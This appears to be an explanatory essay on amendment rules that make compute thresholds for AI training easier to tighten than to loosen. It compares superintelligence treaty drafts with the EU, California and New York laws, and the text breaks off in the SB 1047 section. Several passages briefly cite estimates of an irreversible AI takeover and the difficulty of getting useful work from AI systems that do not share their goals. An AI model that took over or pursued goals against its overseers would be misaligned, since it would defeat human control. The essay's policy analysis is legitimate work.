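# Amendment rules that make AI thresholds easier to tighten than to relax

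## What a one-way amendment rule is

Some laws and treaty proposals regulate artificial intelligence by setting thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. A threshold can become wrong within a few years as chips get cheaper, training methods improve, and people learn more about which models are dangerous, so the law needs a procedure for changing it. This procedure, called the amendment rule, specifies who may change the threshold, by what vote, on what evidence, after what delay, and what happens if nobody acts.

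A one-way amendment rule makes it easier to tighten a threshold (lower the permitted number) than to loosen it (raise the number). The term "one-way" is approximate, since most of these rules still permit loosening.

A treaty might ban anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 operations and have a council of twelve states meet every year to decide whether to change that limit. The council is invented, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban at that level in their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and aim to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans until it can be done safely.

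### Why regulators count computation

Training a model means running a huge number of additions and multiplications that adjust the model's internal values until its outputs improve. Engineers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total for the whole training process is the model's training compute. This total is different from a chip's speed, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so reaching 10^24 in a week would take more than five thousand of them.

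Lawmakers care about what a model can do. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the finished system, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. Developers know in advance how much compute they will use because they have to budget for it, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing their code or data. The hardware is also hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and that a handful of firms control key steps in making them. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy.

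More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk, though good enough to identify the models that deserve a closer look.

More recent evidence suggests that compute is a reasonable proxy for capability, with some exceptions. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used test results from about seven thousand model versions. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed at a given level of pre-training compute (the compute of the main training run, before later refinements). They fitted the curve on older models and checked it on newer ones. It held up well on four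 of the six tests, but in mathematics the best attainable score at a fixed level of compute kept rising. A fixed compute threshold may therefore hold some abilities roughly in place while others keep improving. However, their main comparisons looked only about one quarter ahead, and a treaty has to last longer than that.

The count also leaves out computation a model uses after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can sample many answers or reason at length. Ansari still considers training thresholds a useful but insufficient first screen.

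Thresholds can also loosen through drift. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, rises as methods improve. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If efficiency triples in a year, the historical rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10^24 FLOP next year will have an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, with this year as the base. A ban that stays at 10^24 FLOP therefore permits more capable models every year, even though nobody has voted to relax it.

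Heim and Koessler think the threshold may need to go up as well as down over time. Research may show that models above it pose little risk, or society may get better at coping with them, and either would be a reason to raise it. Cheaper chips and better methods also let startups and academics train models that only large companies could once afford. Efficiency gains are therefore a reason both to lower the threshold, so that it keeps covering the same capabilities, and to raise it, so that it doesn't burden small developers.

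### Bans and duties

A prohibition threshold is a level of training compute above which the law bans training. Above a duty threshold, a developer may still train but must meet extra obligations. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer who crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and mitigate its risks. A 2023 United States executive order required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. Prohibition thresholds appear in treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists several, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, alongside thresholds that would bring only licensing or monitoring. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24.

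Under a duty threshold, developers keep training models above the line and report what they find, so the regulator gradually learns whether the line needs amending. Under a ban, nobody who obeys the treaty trains above 10^24, so the council has to judge from smaller models whether larger ones would be safe. Scher and colleagues provide for tests on models trained below their limit, partly to inform changes to it. A misplaced duty threshold is also easier to tolerate. Under the AI Act, for example, a developer can try to show that a model above the line poses no systemic risk.

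### The parts of the rule

A simple, even-handed rule for the council of twelve might let any member propose a higher or lower limit and require seven votes to adopt it. Whoever wants the change would have to make the case for it, and the new limit would take effect after ninety days. If no proposal got seven votes, the limit would stay at 10^24.

An amendment rule has five parts: who proposes a change, what vote is needed, who bears the burden of proof, what delay applies, and the reversion point. The reversion point is the rule that applies when a vote fails or a deadline passes without a decision. Here, as in most rules, it is the existing threshold, but a rule can specify something else.

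A symmetric amendment rule can still make a threshold hard to change. If the treaty required all twelve votes for any change, the threshold would hardly ever move, but the rule would be symmetric because a single state could block a tightening as easily as a loosening. Scher and colleagues describe their draft as resilient to short-term pressure to relax its thresholds, because changes need consensus on an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. That is true, but the same requirement also makes the thresholds hard to lower, and a threshold that can't be lowered becomes a weaker limit as algorithmic efficiency rises.

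A one-way rule changes at least one of the five parts for amendments in one direction only. The right to propose is the simplest to change. For example, any member may propose a lower threshold, while only the council's scientific staff may propose a higher one. The main devices change the other parts.

| Device | What it does | Example for the council of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| One-way ratchet | Allows tightening and forbids loosening | The council lowers the limit to 5 × 10^23, and no later vote can restore 10^24 |
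| Supermajority to loosen | Demands a share of votes larger than half, such as two-thirds or three-quarters, to raise the number | Seven votes lower the limit; raising it takes nine |
| Evidence test for loosening only | Requires a finding of safety before the number can rise | The council may vote on a higher limit only after its scientists certify that developers can control models of that size |
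| Waiting period for loosening only | Delays a higher number for longer than a lower one | A lower limit binds after thirty days, a higher one after a year |
| Emergency tightening | Lets an official lower the number at once, subject to later confirmation | The director halves the limit overnight; the old limit returns after thirty days unless the council confirms the change |
| Sunset clause | Ends a rule or an exemption on a set date unless someone renews it | An exemption for medical models ends after five years |
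| Default-tightening schedule | Lowers the number automatically unless the responsible body votes to stop it | The limit halves every January unless seven members vote against it |

Scher and colleagues' draft contains versions of two of these. It lets the chief administrator change a threshold immediately where inaction poses a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The wording would cover a change in either direction, but the security-risk condition suits tightening much better than loosening. They also suggest that lifting the restrictions might require a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of solving its problems, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. These conditions are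 an evidence test for loosening, though they leave its details open.

Unlike the other rules, the default-tightening schedule lowers the limit unless members vote to stop it. Members who want a lower limit have to win a vote under a supermajority rule, but under the schedule they only have to prevent their opponents from winning one. If stopping the January cut takes seven votes, six members can let it go ahead by withholding theirs. If it takes nine, four members can. A supermajority requirement favours whoever prefers the reversion point, which is the outcome if no vote passes, so the same nine-vote requirement can protect either a high limit or scheduled cuts.

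Automatic rules can also loosen a threshold by default. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that stays an order of magnitude below the largest model trained so far, so it rises without a vote as developers train larger models. This could work for a threshold that triggers duties, but it would be circular for a ban, since a ban that worked would stop the largest model from getting any larger. Another option is to fix the threshold in effective compute, much as governments index pensions to inflation, so that the permitted FLOP falls as methods improve. But both Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law & AI article note that there is no agreed way to measure effective compute.

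These devices do little if the limit can be loosened without changing the number. The AI Act counts computation spent on fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and on generating synthetic training data, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Switching from the first definition to the second would allow more total computation under the same number. Exemptions can also loosen the limit. Scher and colleagues' draft lets its technical body authorise training above the ban threshold for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, subject to a veto by any member of the executive council. If a treaty requires nine votes to raise the number but only seven to grant an exemption, seven votes are in effect enough to relax the limit.

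### A sunset clause can point either way

People sometimes speak of sunset clauses as if they were cautious by nature. Whether they are depends on what expires.

A sunset clause on the ban itself would loosen the treaty by default, because the limit of 10^24 would end in 2032 unless the council renewed it. If renewal took two-thirds of the council, or eight votes, five states that dislike the ban could end it by declining to renew. Under the even-handed rule, they would have needed seven votes to raise the limit.

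If the sunset applies to an exemption instead, the rule tightens by default. For example, the council might let hospitals train medical models above the limit until 2032. If nobody acts, the ban then applies in full. The same five states can cause this, again by declining to renew.

Emergency tightening usually has a sunset that loosens the rule again, because the temporary limit expires and the old one comes back. The sunset keeps a single official from setting policy alone, but it also means that if the council cannot agree, the tighter limit lapses, however good the reason for it was. Scher and colleagues give their treaty as a whole unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. A review is weaker than a sunset, since the ban continues whether or not the conference agrees on anything.

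### Two ways to be wrong

An amendment rule can let a council loosen the limit when larger models are in fact unsafe, or can keep it tight when they are safe.

The first error may let someone train a dangerous model, and if the developer publishes the model's weights (the values that make it work), nobody can recall them. The second error deprives people of whatever benefits the forbidden models would have given them. Even Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty means giving up beneficial capabilities, and they warn that overzealous officials could impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little or no benefit.

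A limit can stay too tight for too long because of status-quo bias or lock-in. Status-quo bias is a preference for the current arrangement because it is current, and it can keep a limit in place even where a bare majority could change it. Lock-in is the persistence of a rule after most of those entitled to change it would prefer another. If eight of the twelve states want a higher limit but the treaty requires nine votes, the limit stays, no matter how open those eight are to change. Both can also preserve a limit that is too loose.

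Almost everyone accepts that thresholds can be too loose or too strict. Supporters of one-way rules argue that excessive looseness could be catastrophic and permanent, while a council that has been too strict can correct itself the following year. Critics reply that lost years of medicine and research can't be recovered either, and that a rule that makes loosening hard also makes excessive strictness hard to correct. The two sides disagree about how harmful each error is relative to the other, and how far each can be undone.

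## How proposed bans on superintelligence would change their limits

Nobody who has drafted a ban on superintelligence claims to know the right numerical limit, so the drafts let someone change it later. Even the strictest would let it rise someday. The drafts differ on who may change the limit and what happens when those people disagree.

### Two states and a thirty-day cut

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most detailed. Besides the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and the permission requirement above 10^22, it limits post-training, which is further training of a model after its main run, to 10^23 FLOP. This third limit is meant for existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A treaty can't stop people from using those models, but it can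 prevent large upgrades to them.

The main cap is slightly below the compute used to train some well-known 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they think a cap that is too high would do enormous harm. This argument is usually made for one-way amendment rules. They use it to justify a cautious starting number, while their amendment rule treats tightening and relaxing the cap almost alike.

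The Executive Council starts with the United States and China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to the draft, says they may remain its only members. A technical body below the council coordinates monitoring and maintains the definitions, and is led by a Director-General whom the council appoints. The technical body may change any of the three thresholds unless a council member vetoes the change. In an emergency, the Director-General may change one for thirty days without the council's approval.

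Suppose the technical body tests a model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and finds that it can do much of the work of designing better training methods. The Director-General cuts the cap to 10^23 that afternoon. Thirty days later, one council member votes to keep the cut and the other vetoes it, so the cap returns to 10^24. The member who vetoed the cut didn't have to show that such models are safe or give any other reason. The clause lets the Director-General tighten the cap quickly, but a lasting change in either direction needs both states to agree.

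The draft does not settle whether the objecting state could veto the cut before it expires. Each member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, so the state might try to use it on the second day, but the clause on urgent changes keeps them in effect for thirty days. The draft also leaves open whether the Director-General may make the same cut again on day thirty-one. If that is allowed, a stubborn Director-General could keep the cap at 10^23 for months. The council can recall the Director-General, but its decisions need consensus, so the state that liked the cut could block the recall.

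The thresholds would be harder to change if more members had vetoes. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes, to keep the agreement flexible, but they expect that other powerful states may join the council. If each member independently had an 80 percent chance of supporting a particular change, whether a cut or an increase, two members would both support it 64 percent of the time, and five would all support it only 33 percent of the time.

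### What the official cap leaves out

The state that lost the vote over the 10^23 cap can still impose that cap in practice through its inspectors. Every training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the draft doesn't restrict their grounds for refusing. The state can therefore tell its inspectors to refuse every run above 10^23 FLOP, whatever the official cap is.

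No state can relax the limit alone, so a government that wants to allow runs of 10^25 needs the other government to agree. The draft therefore favors tightening more than its amendment clause suggests, at least between 10^22 and 10^24. Below 10^22, developers don't need approval, and a state that wants a tighter limit has to get it through the council. A state that refused to approve any run might also provoke the other to do the same or leave the agreement.

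Lowering the cap to 10^23 operations would also require a smaller limit on unmonitored clusters. The agreement lets people keep clusters of up to sixteen H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of these chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A secret run at the current cap of 10^24 would therefore be too slow to be practical, but the same chips would reach 10^23 in 73 days.

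The Director-General can cut the cluster limit under the same thirty-day clause. But when the agreement enters into force, states get 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into monitored facilities. Smaller clusters would probably be harder to find, so an emergency cut could easily lapse before anyone had finished collecting the chips.

A fixed cap permits more capable AI as training methods improve, and Scher and colleagues deal with this mainly by restricting research. Their draft bans or controls work that would greatly reduce the compute needed to train general-purpose AI, so that the cap doesn't have to keep falling to have the same effect. It also limits runs above 10^22 to a list of approved techniques, so a new training method is illegal at that scale until the technical body adds it. Inaction here favours the tighter rule, unlike with an emergency cut.

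If the research ban leaks, though, a state that wants more capable models can veto every reduction and wait.

### Loosening by emergency or exemption

The Director-General could also use the thirty-day clause to raise a threshold in response to a security risk. Suppose a country outside the agreement were training a model for cyberattacks. The Director-General might decide that defenders need a stronger model than the cap allows, and raise the cap to 10^25 for thirty days.

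At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, about 3,900 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in thirty days, and the largest data centres hold more than 100,000 such chips. The cap then returns to 10^24, but any model trained in the meantime still exists. A mistaken emergency increase can therefore leave behind a model that the usual cap would have prohibited, while a mistaken emergency cut delays developers by a month.

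American and Chinese inspectors would still have to approve the run, which is a serious safeguard. But a simple fix would be to let the Director-General lower a threshold in an emergency and not raise it. Under this narrow one-way rule, the council could still raise the cap by consensus.

Exemptions are a more likely way to loosen the ban. The technical body may exempt any activity that the Director-General considers safe, not just activities for purposes such as medicine. The draft sets no maximum size for an exempt training run and no expiry date for exemptions. Either council member can veto an exemption, but it stands if both stay silent, whereas an emergency cut lapses if both stay silent. Those defaults look backwards for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, and a drafter could fix them by giving exemptions an expiry date.

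The definitions could also be used to loosen the limit. Computers can perform each operation at higher or lower numerical precision, and developers increasingly use low precision to save time. The draft counts either the total operations or the equivalent number at a standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so developers can't get under the cap by changing the precision. The technical body may revise this definition too, subject to the same vetoes.

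Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, but the articles don't include them. The amendment rule guards against one reckless government raising the threshold alone, but the United States and China can raise it together without a finding that doing so is safe.

### Majority rule in the book's treaty

The companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has its own version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Much of it closely matches the institute's draft, including the 10^24 cap and the thirty-day clause. But it creates a council of fifteen states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and no state has a veto over the thresholds.

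These rules would change how the council decides whether to keep the emergency cut to 10^23. At the end of the thirty days, the council would seek consensus. If it had not reached one after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting would decide. If all fifteen voted, eight states could keep the cut over the objections of the other seven. A vote requires only ten states to be present, so if only ten attended, six could be enough.

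The same majority could raise the cap, so eight states could set it at 10^25 even if the United States and China both voted no. Majority rule is better than a veto if one or two important states will always resist tightening, because the others can still lower the cap as training methods improve. A veto is safer if most governments will come under pressure to relax the cap, because a single cautious state can block them. Neither draft lets a majority lower the cap while requiring a larger majority to raise it. Neither uses the same supermajority for both, as the International Whaling Commission does for its catch limits.

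Oddly, the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* requires more votes to grant an exemption from its training cap than to raise the cap for everybody. Under Article IV, two-thirds of the council, or ten of its fifteen states, must approve training above the cap for a purpose such as medicine, while eight states can raise the cap itself. If nine states supported a hospital group that wanted to train one large model, they couldn't grant it an exemption, but they could raise the general cap, let the hospitals train their model, and then lower the cap again.

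The two drafts also differ on whether a run can proceed without a response from the agency. In the book's version, a developer who reports a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead if the agency hasn't responded within thirty days, although the agency can extend that deadline. In the institute's version, the developer has to wait for written approval. Both drafts set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, but an overworked agency would let runs below it proceed under the book's version and delay them under the institute's.

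The treaty's articles are much harder to change than its definitions and methods. Article XIV of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty lets the agency change definitions and methods with a majority of the council, but requires an amendment for fundamental revisions. An amendment needs support from a third of the member states to be formally considered, and a single negative vote then defeats it. If the council recommends an amendment, it instead passes unless a state rejects it within ninety days.

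Much then depends on which changes count as fundamental. Article IV expressly lets the agency modify the thresholds, so moving from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 is surely a technical change. Moving to 10^28 would make the ban almost meaningless, and opponents could argue that it revises the treaty's purpose and needs every state's consent. The treaty doesn't define the line between technical and fundamental changes, so depending on who wins that argument, eight votes might be enough or a single objection might block the change. The ambiguity matters less in the institute's draft, where the Executive Council also decides amendments by consensus.

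If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* raises the limit for an unmonitored cluster to sixteen H100s, twice the number the book called clearly safe. Its drafters think the higher limit is probably still safe for some time. Scher and colleagues use the same limit but say it might have to come back down to eight.

### Evidence without a vote

Andrea Miotti, who founded the advocacy group ControlAI, co-wrote a shorter proposed treaty in 2023 around a global compute cap. It starts with a prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP and a duty threshold of 10^21 FLOP. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the prohibition threshold. The text says that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, which gives the meeting a reason to lower the threshold, but it provides no voting rule for doing so.

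The treaty has an international agency adjust both thresholds. However, the agency doesn't exist when the treaty enters into force, and the member states promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it. Until they succeed, states have no procedure for settling disagreements about the cap. It presumably stays at 10^24, which in effect favors whoever is content with a fixed number.

Once the agency exists, it may lift the prohibition threshold if it has "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Lowering the threshold requires no such evidence. The test is demanding, but it has two weaknesses. First, the agency is also supposed to research very powerful AI systems, so it would be judging its own work. Second, the test applies only to lifting the threshold, and the agency has a separate, general power to adjust it. An agency that wanted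 to raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 could call the change an adjustment and avoid the test.

Miotti's treaty also lets each country regulate more strictly than the treaty requires. A government could ban training above 10^23 at home, but it couldn't permit 10^25. These minimum standards are one-way rules at the national level, and they avoid the problem of a veto because a state can tighten its own limit without other states' agreement. They do little about dangers that cross borders, though, because a country with a cap of 10^23 is still exposed to a model that its neighbour trains at 10^24.

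ControlAI's own plan, *A Narrow Path*, relies more on time. It proposes a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models, with licences for models above certain compute thresholds and national regulators independent of political decision-making. If the moratorium expires after twenty years, the limit loosens by default, but if twenty years is a minimum, someone still has to decide then whether it is safe to proceed. Independent regulators might resist pressure to relax the rules before then. But regulators who are independent only in name could accept under-reported training runs and lenient tests, which would loosen the limit without any amendment.

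The worked example in the appendixes to Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) caps training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the other drafts, and caps running a model at 10^20 operations per second. The United States would first pause on its own and then negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would agree on limits with the member states.

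Aguirre would let the agency lower the cap where necessary to compensate for better algorithms, and raise it if doing so is safe and advisable. He suggests provable safety guarantees as the standard for raising it. Nobody can currently offer such a guarantee for a large general-purpose model, so this test could keep the cap in place for a very long time. He doesn't specify a vote for either decision, but under his table of safety standards, systems above the cap remain illegal until there is an international agreement to lift it.

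Aguirre also proposes building a similar default into the hardware. Large clusters would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing. Without it, the chips would stop, so a stalemate among officials would reduce the amount of computing available.

The initial American pause could end for a different reason. Aguirre writes that the United States might signal to other countries that it may lift the pause if they refuse to take similar steps. The United States could then loosen the limit because a rival hasn't cooperated, whether or not anyone has learned that larger models are safe.

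### Plans that expect limits to rise

Some people who want to slow AI down plan for limits to rise. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes four options for pacing automated AI development in the United States. It came out a week after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for the tools to do this. The first option is a temporary pause, which the group sees as a stopgap until the government can put measures in place that let training resume.

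The second option controls how companies divide their computing power. Companies might have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The government would measure what the best models can do and adjust these minimums. Raising them would tighten the rule. The safety share would start at about 5 percent, and the group would increase it only once the research seemed to be advancing safety without advancing capabilities too much.

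The third option limits the AI systems that companies may use to do AI research. The group's best guess is a rule allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This limit loosens without a vote, since a model that finishes training in January becomes available in October. Companies may keep training new models in the meantime, so the rule avoids the circularity of a ban tied to the largest existing model.

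The rule also adapts to the speed of progress. When models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule has little effect. When they improve quickly, it keeps companies well behind their newest systems. A fixed FLOP cap adapts only if someone changes the number. However, the nine-month rule only delays the use of a model, so companies will eventually be able to use any model, however dangerous, unless the government intervenes.

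The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly, if regulators can make that work. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company's work is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government might require companies to keep that risk below about 1 percent a month. Companies could train more capable models whenever they had a good enough case that it was safe. In its example, the group assumes that AI development at full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that this regime would reduce it to around 40 percent. The group calls the resulting threshold "enormously high".

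The proposal would let the government change this threshold in response to China. If China adopted similar regulations, the United States could respond in kind, and if China accelerated, the United States could relax the limit. The reasoning is that American restraint improves safety less when somebody else is about to build the same system. But companies are also most likely to neglect safety during a race, so the limit would loosen at a dangerous time. A rule like Miotti's or Aguirre's evidence test would keep the cap in place then, though the rival might build the system first.

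The two camps disagree most sharply about whether more capable AI helps to solve the safety problem. The AI Futures Project argues that a constant slowdown wastes much of the time it gains, because most of that time comes while models are relatively weak, and time is worth more once they can help with alignment research and AI governance. If this is right, a cap that nobody can raise keeps researchers from using some of their best tools.

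Scher and colleagues consider it reckless to rely on AI systems for that help. Early human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need to know either that these systems shared their goals or that they could get useful work out of systems that didn't. Given this uncertainty, Scher and colleagues favor preparing for a long halt and shortening it if the problem proves easier than expected. Shortening the halt would still require a way to loosen the limit, and the evidence for loosening would matter more than the number of votes.

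The AI Futures Project accepts that its preferred option has a weakness that simple compute rules mostly avoid. The limit can rise whenever the evidence justifies it, so it depends on how well the assessors judge that evidence. Companies will press the assessors to say that their models are safe, and a hostile government could use a subjective risk estimate to punish a company it dislikes.

The table compares the amendment rules of the plans that assign the power to change their limits.

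| Plan | Who can tighten | Who can loosen | What holds if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The Director-General for thirty days; the technical body for longer, if neither the United States nor China vetoes it. Either state's inspectors can also refuse runs above 10^22 FLOP | The technical body, if neither state vetoes it, by raising the cap or granting exemptions. The thirty-day clause could also cover an increase | The existing cap, initially 10^24 FLOP; an emergency change lapses |
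| If Anyone Builds It | The Director-General for thirty days; a majority of the council for longer | A majority of the council for the cap, or two-thirds for an exemption. The thirty-day clause could also cover an increase | The majority decides; without one, the existing cap stays |
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | A future agency; each country within its own borders | The future agency, which needs "compelling evidence" of safety to lift the cap | No voting rule; presumably the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP |
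| Keep the Future Human | An international agency, to compensate for better algorithms | The agency, on something like provable safety guarantees | Training above the cap, initially 10^27 FLOP, stays illegal |
| AI Futures Project | The US government, using measurements of capability or risk | The US government, including in response to China; under the nine-month rule, the passage of time | Under the nine-month rule, the limit keeps rising without a decision |

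## What AI laws and bills say about raising and lowering thresholds

The European Union, California and New York have all enacted compute thresholds, and none of them makes the number harder to raise than to lower. The EU's AI Act does contain one-way tests, but they apply to a list of uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, and not to the compute threshold.

### The European threshold can move either way

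Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Paragraph 3 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the threshold when necessary to make it "reflect the state of the art". It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments, but doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

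If new training methods let a developer match the best models with only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission would have a good reason to lower the threshold, because a very capable model would otherwise escape the extra duties. If instead the best models used 10^27 FLOP and a model trained with 10^25 had become ordinary, the Commission could cite the same words to raise the threshold. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising it, because it compares models with the most advanced ones. A model that was among the best in 2024 can therefore fall outside the definition even though it is no safer than before.

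The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) can block but don't have to approve. Each has three months to object and can extend that by another three. Blocking the act requires votes from 361 of the Parliament's 720 members, or from 20 of the 27 governments if they represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. These requirements are hard to meet and are the same whether the Commission raises or lowers the threshold, so the choice is largely the Commission's.

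If the Commission does nothing, the threshold stays at 10^25. A member state could sue it for failing to act, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission so much discretion that the case would be hard to win. The Commission's power to amend lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If either objected, the threshold would stay where it was at the time until the EU passed new legislation.

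The rules for individual models are less even-handed, because they make it easier to add a model than to release one. The Commission can decide on its own initiative that a model below the 10^25 threshold is capable enough to carry the extra duties. A developer whose model is above the threshold can avoid those duties only by persuading the Commission that the model is an exception. These rules don't prevent the Commission from raising the threshold for all models.

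### A one-way test for a list of uses

A separate part of the EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, and *Article 7* lets the Commission add or remove uses.

To add a use, the Commission must find that the use falls within an area already in the annex and is at least as risky as the uses already there. To remove one, the Commission must find that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it "does not decrease the overall level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights. Adding a use has no equivalent of that last condition.

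Under the two risk tests, the same level of risk can be enough to keep a use on the list but not enough to add a new one. Suppose officials scored risk out of ten, every listed use scored at least six, and a risk became significant at three. Officials could not add a new use that scored four, but if a listed use's score later fell from six to four, they could not remove it either.

The condition about overall protection matters when a use is harmless because of the regulation, since removing that use from the list could make people less safe. For example, developers of hiring software might test it for discrimination only because the Act requires them to. The software's record would then look excellent, and an official who relied on that record might drop the rule that produced it. The condition requires the Commission to consider what would happen after the removal.

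Article 6 similarly makes loosening optional and tightening compulsory. It exempts some systems in Annex III from the high-risk rules, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Under paragraph 6, the Commission may add or modify exemptions if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. Under paragraph 7, it must delete an exemption if the same standard of evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Paragraph 8 prohibits any change to the exemptions that would reduce overall protection.

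These clauses make the list of uses easier to tighten than to loosen, but only within limits. The Commission can't add a use in an entirely new area, however dangerous, without new legislation. It could also argue that a stricter rule elsewhere makes up for one it wants to drop, because "overall" protection is hard to measure. The high-risk rules that contain Article 7 also don't apply until December 2027, while the compute threshold has applied since August 2025.

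None of this protects the compute threshold. The Commission could raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 without finding that models in between are safe, or that they would stay safe without the duties. The EU could fix this by copying the condition about overall protection into Article 51. There is a reasonable case for leaving it out, though. Officials use the threshold to identify models that deserve a closer look, and they need to be able to move it quickly if cheap computing pushes hundreds of unremarkable models over it.

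### California and New York keep the number in the statute

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The number is part of the statute, so changing it takes another bill, passed by a simple majority in both houses and signed by the governor. The procedure is the same for raising and lowering the threshold, and it stays at 10^26 if nobody acts.

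California's Department of Technology has only an advisory role. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says the department must carry out an annual assessment, the first due by January 2027. The department must recommend whether and how to update the definitions, and it is instructed to keep "frontier model" aimed at models at the frontier of AI development. If the frontier moves to 10^28 operations, the department has a reason to recommend a higher threshold, even if models trained with 10^26 operations are as dangerous as before.

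In its findings, the Legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". But the annual review is designed to follow the frontier upward, so anyone who wants to cover cheaper models has to persuade the Legislature separately. SB 53 requires the same vote to raise a threshold as to lower it, but the advice that lawmakers receive will probably lean towards loosening.

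Lowering the compute threshold alone would also have a limited effect, because SB 53 reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Suppose the Legislature cut the threshold to 10^25 operations, and a startup with revenues of $50 million then trained a model with 3 × 10^25. The startup would have to publish a basic report on the model and notify the state of serious safety incidents, but it wouldn't need to write or follow a safety framework. To impose the full duties on the startup, lawmakers would have to lower the revenue figure too.

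The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two figures. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that it gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. An agency can't normally use such authority to change a number fixed by statute. Instead, the Act has the office recommend updates to the governor and legislative leaders in an annual report starting in 2028. The Act's instructions to the office don't mention the frontier, so New York's procedure is closer to neutral than California's. The 10^26 threshold also stays in place if the office or the legislature does nothing.

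New York wrote a one-way rule into a different part of the Act. The office may let developers report safety incidents under a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. If the federal government later weakens that standard, the office must withdraw its permission. As in Article 6 of the EU AI Act, relaxing the rule is optional but restoring it is mandatory. Legislators evidently knew how to draft such a clause but chose not to include one for the compute threshold.

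### SB 1047 and the price of computing

*SB 1047*, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have let officials change the threshold themselves. It set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations and would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models.

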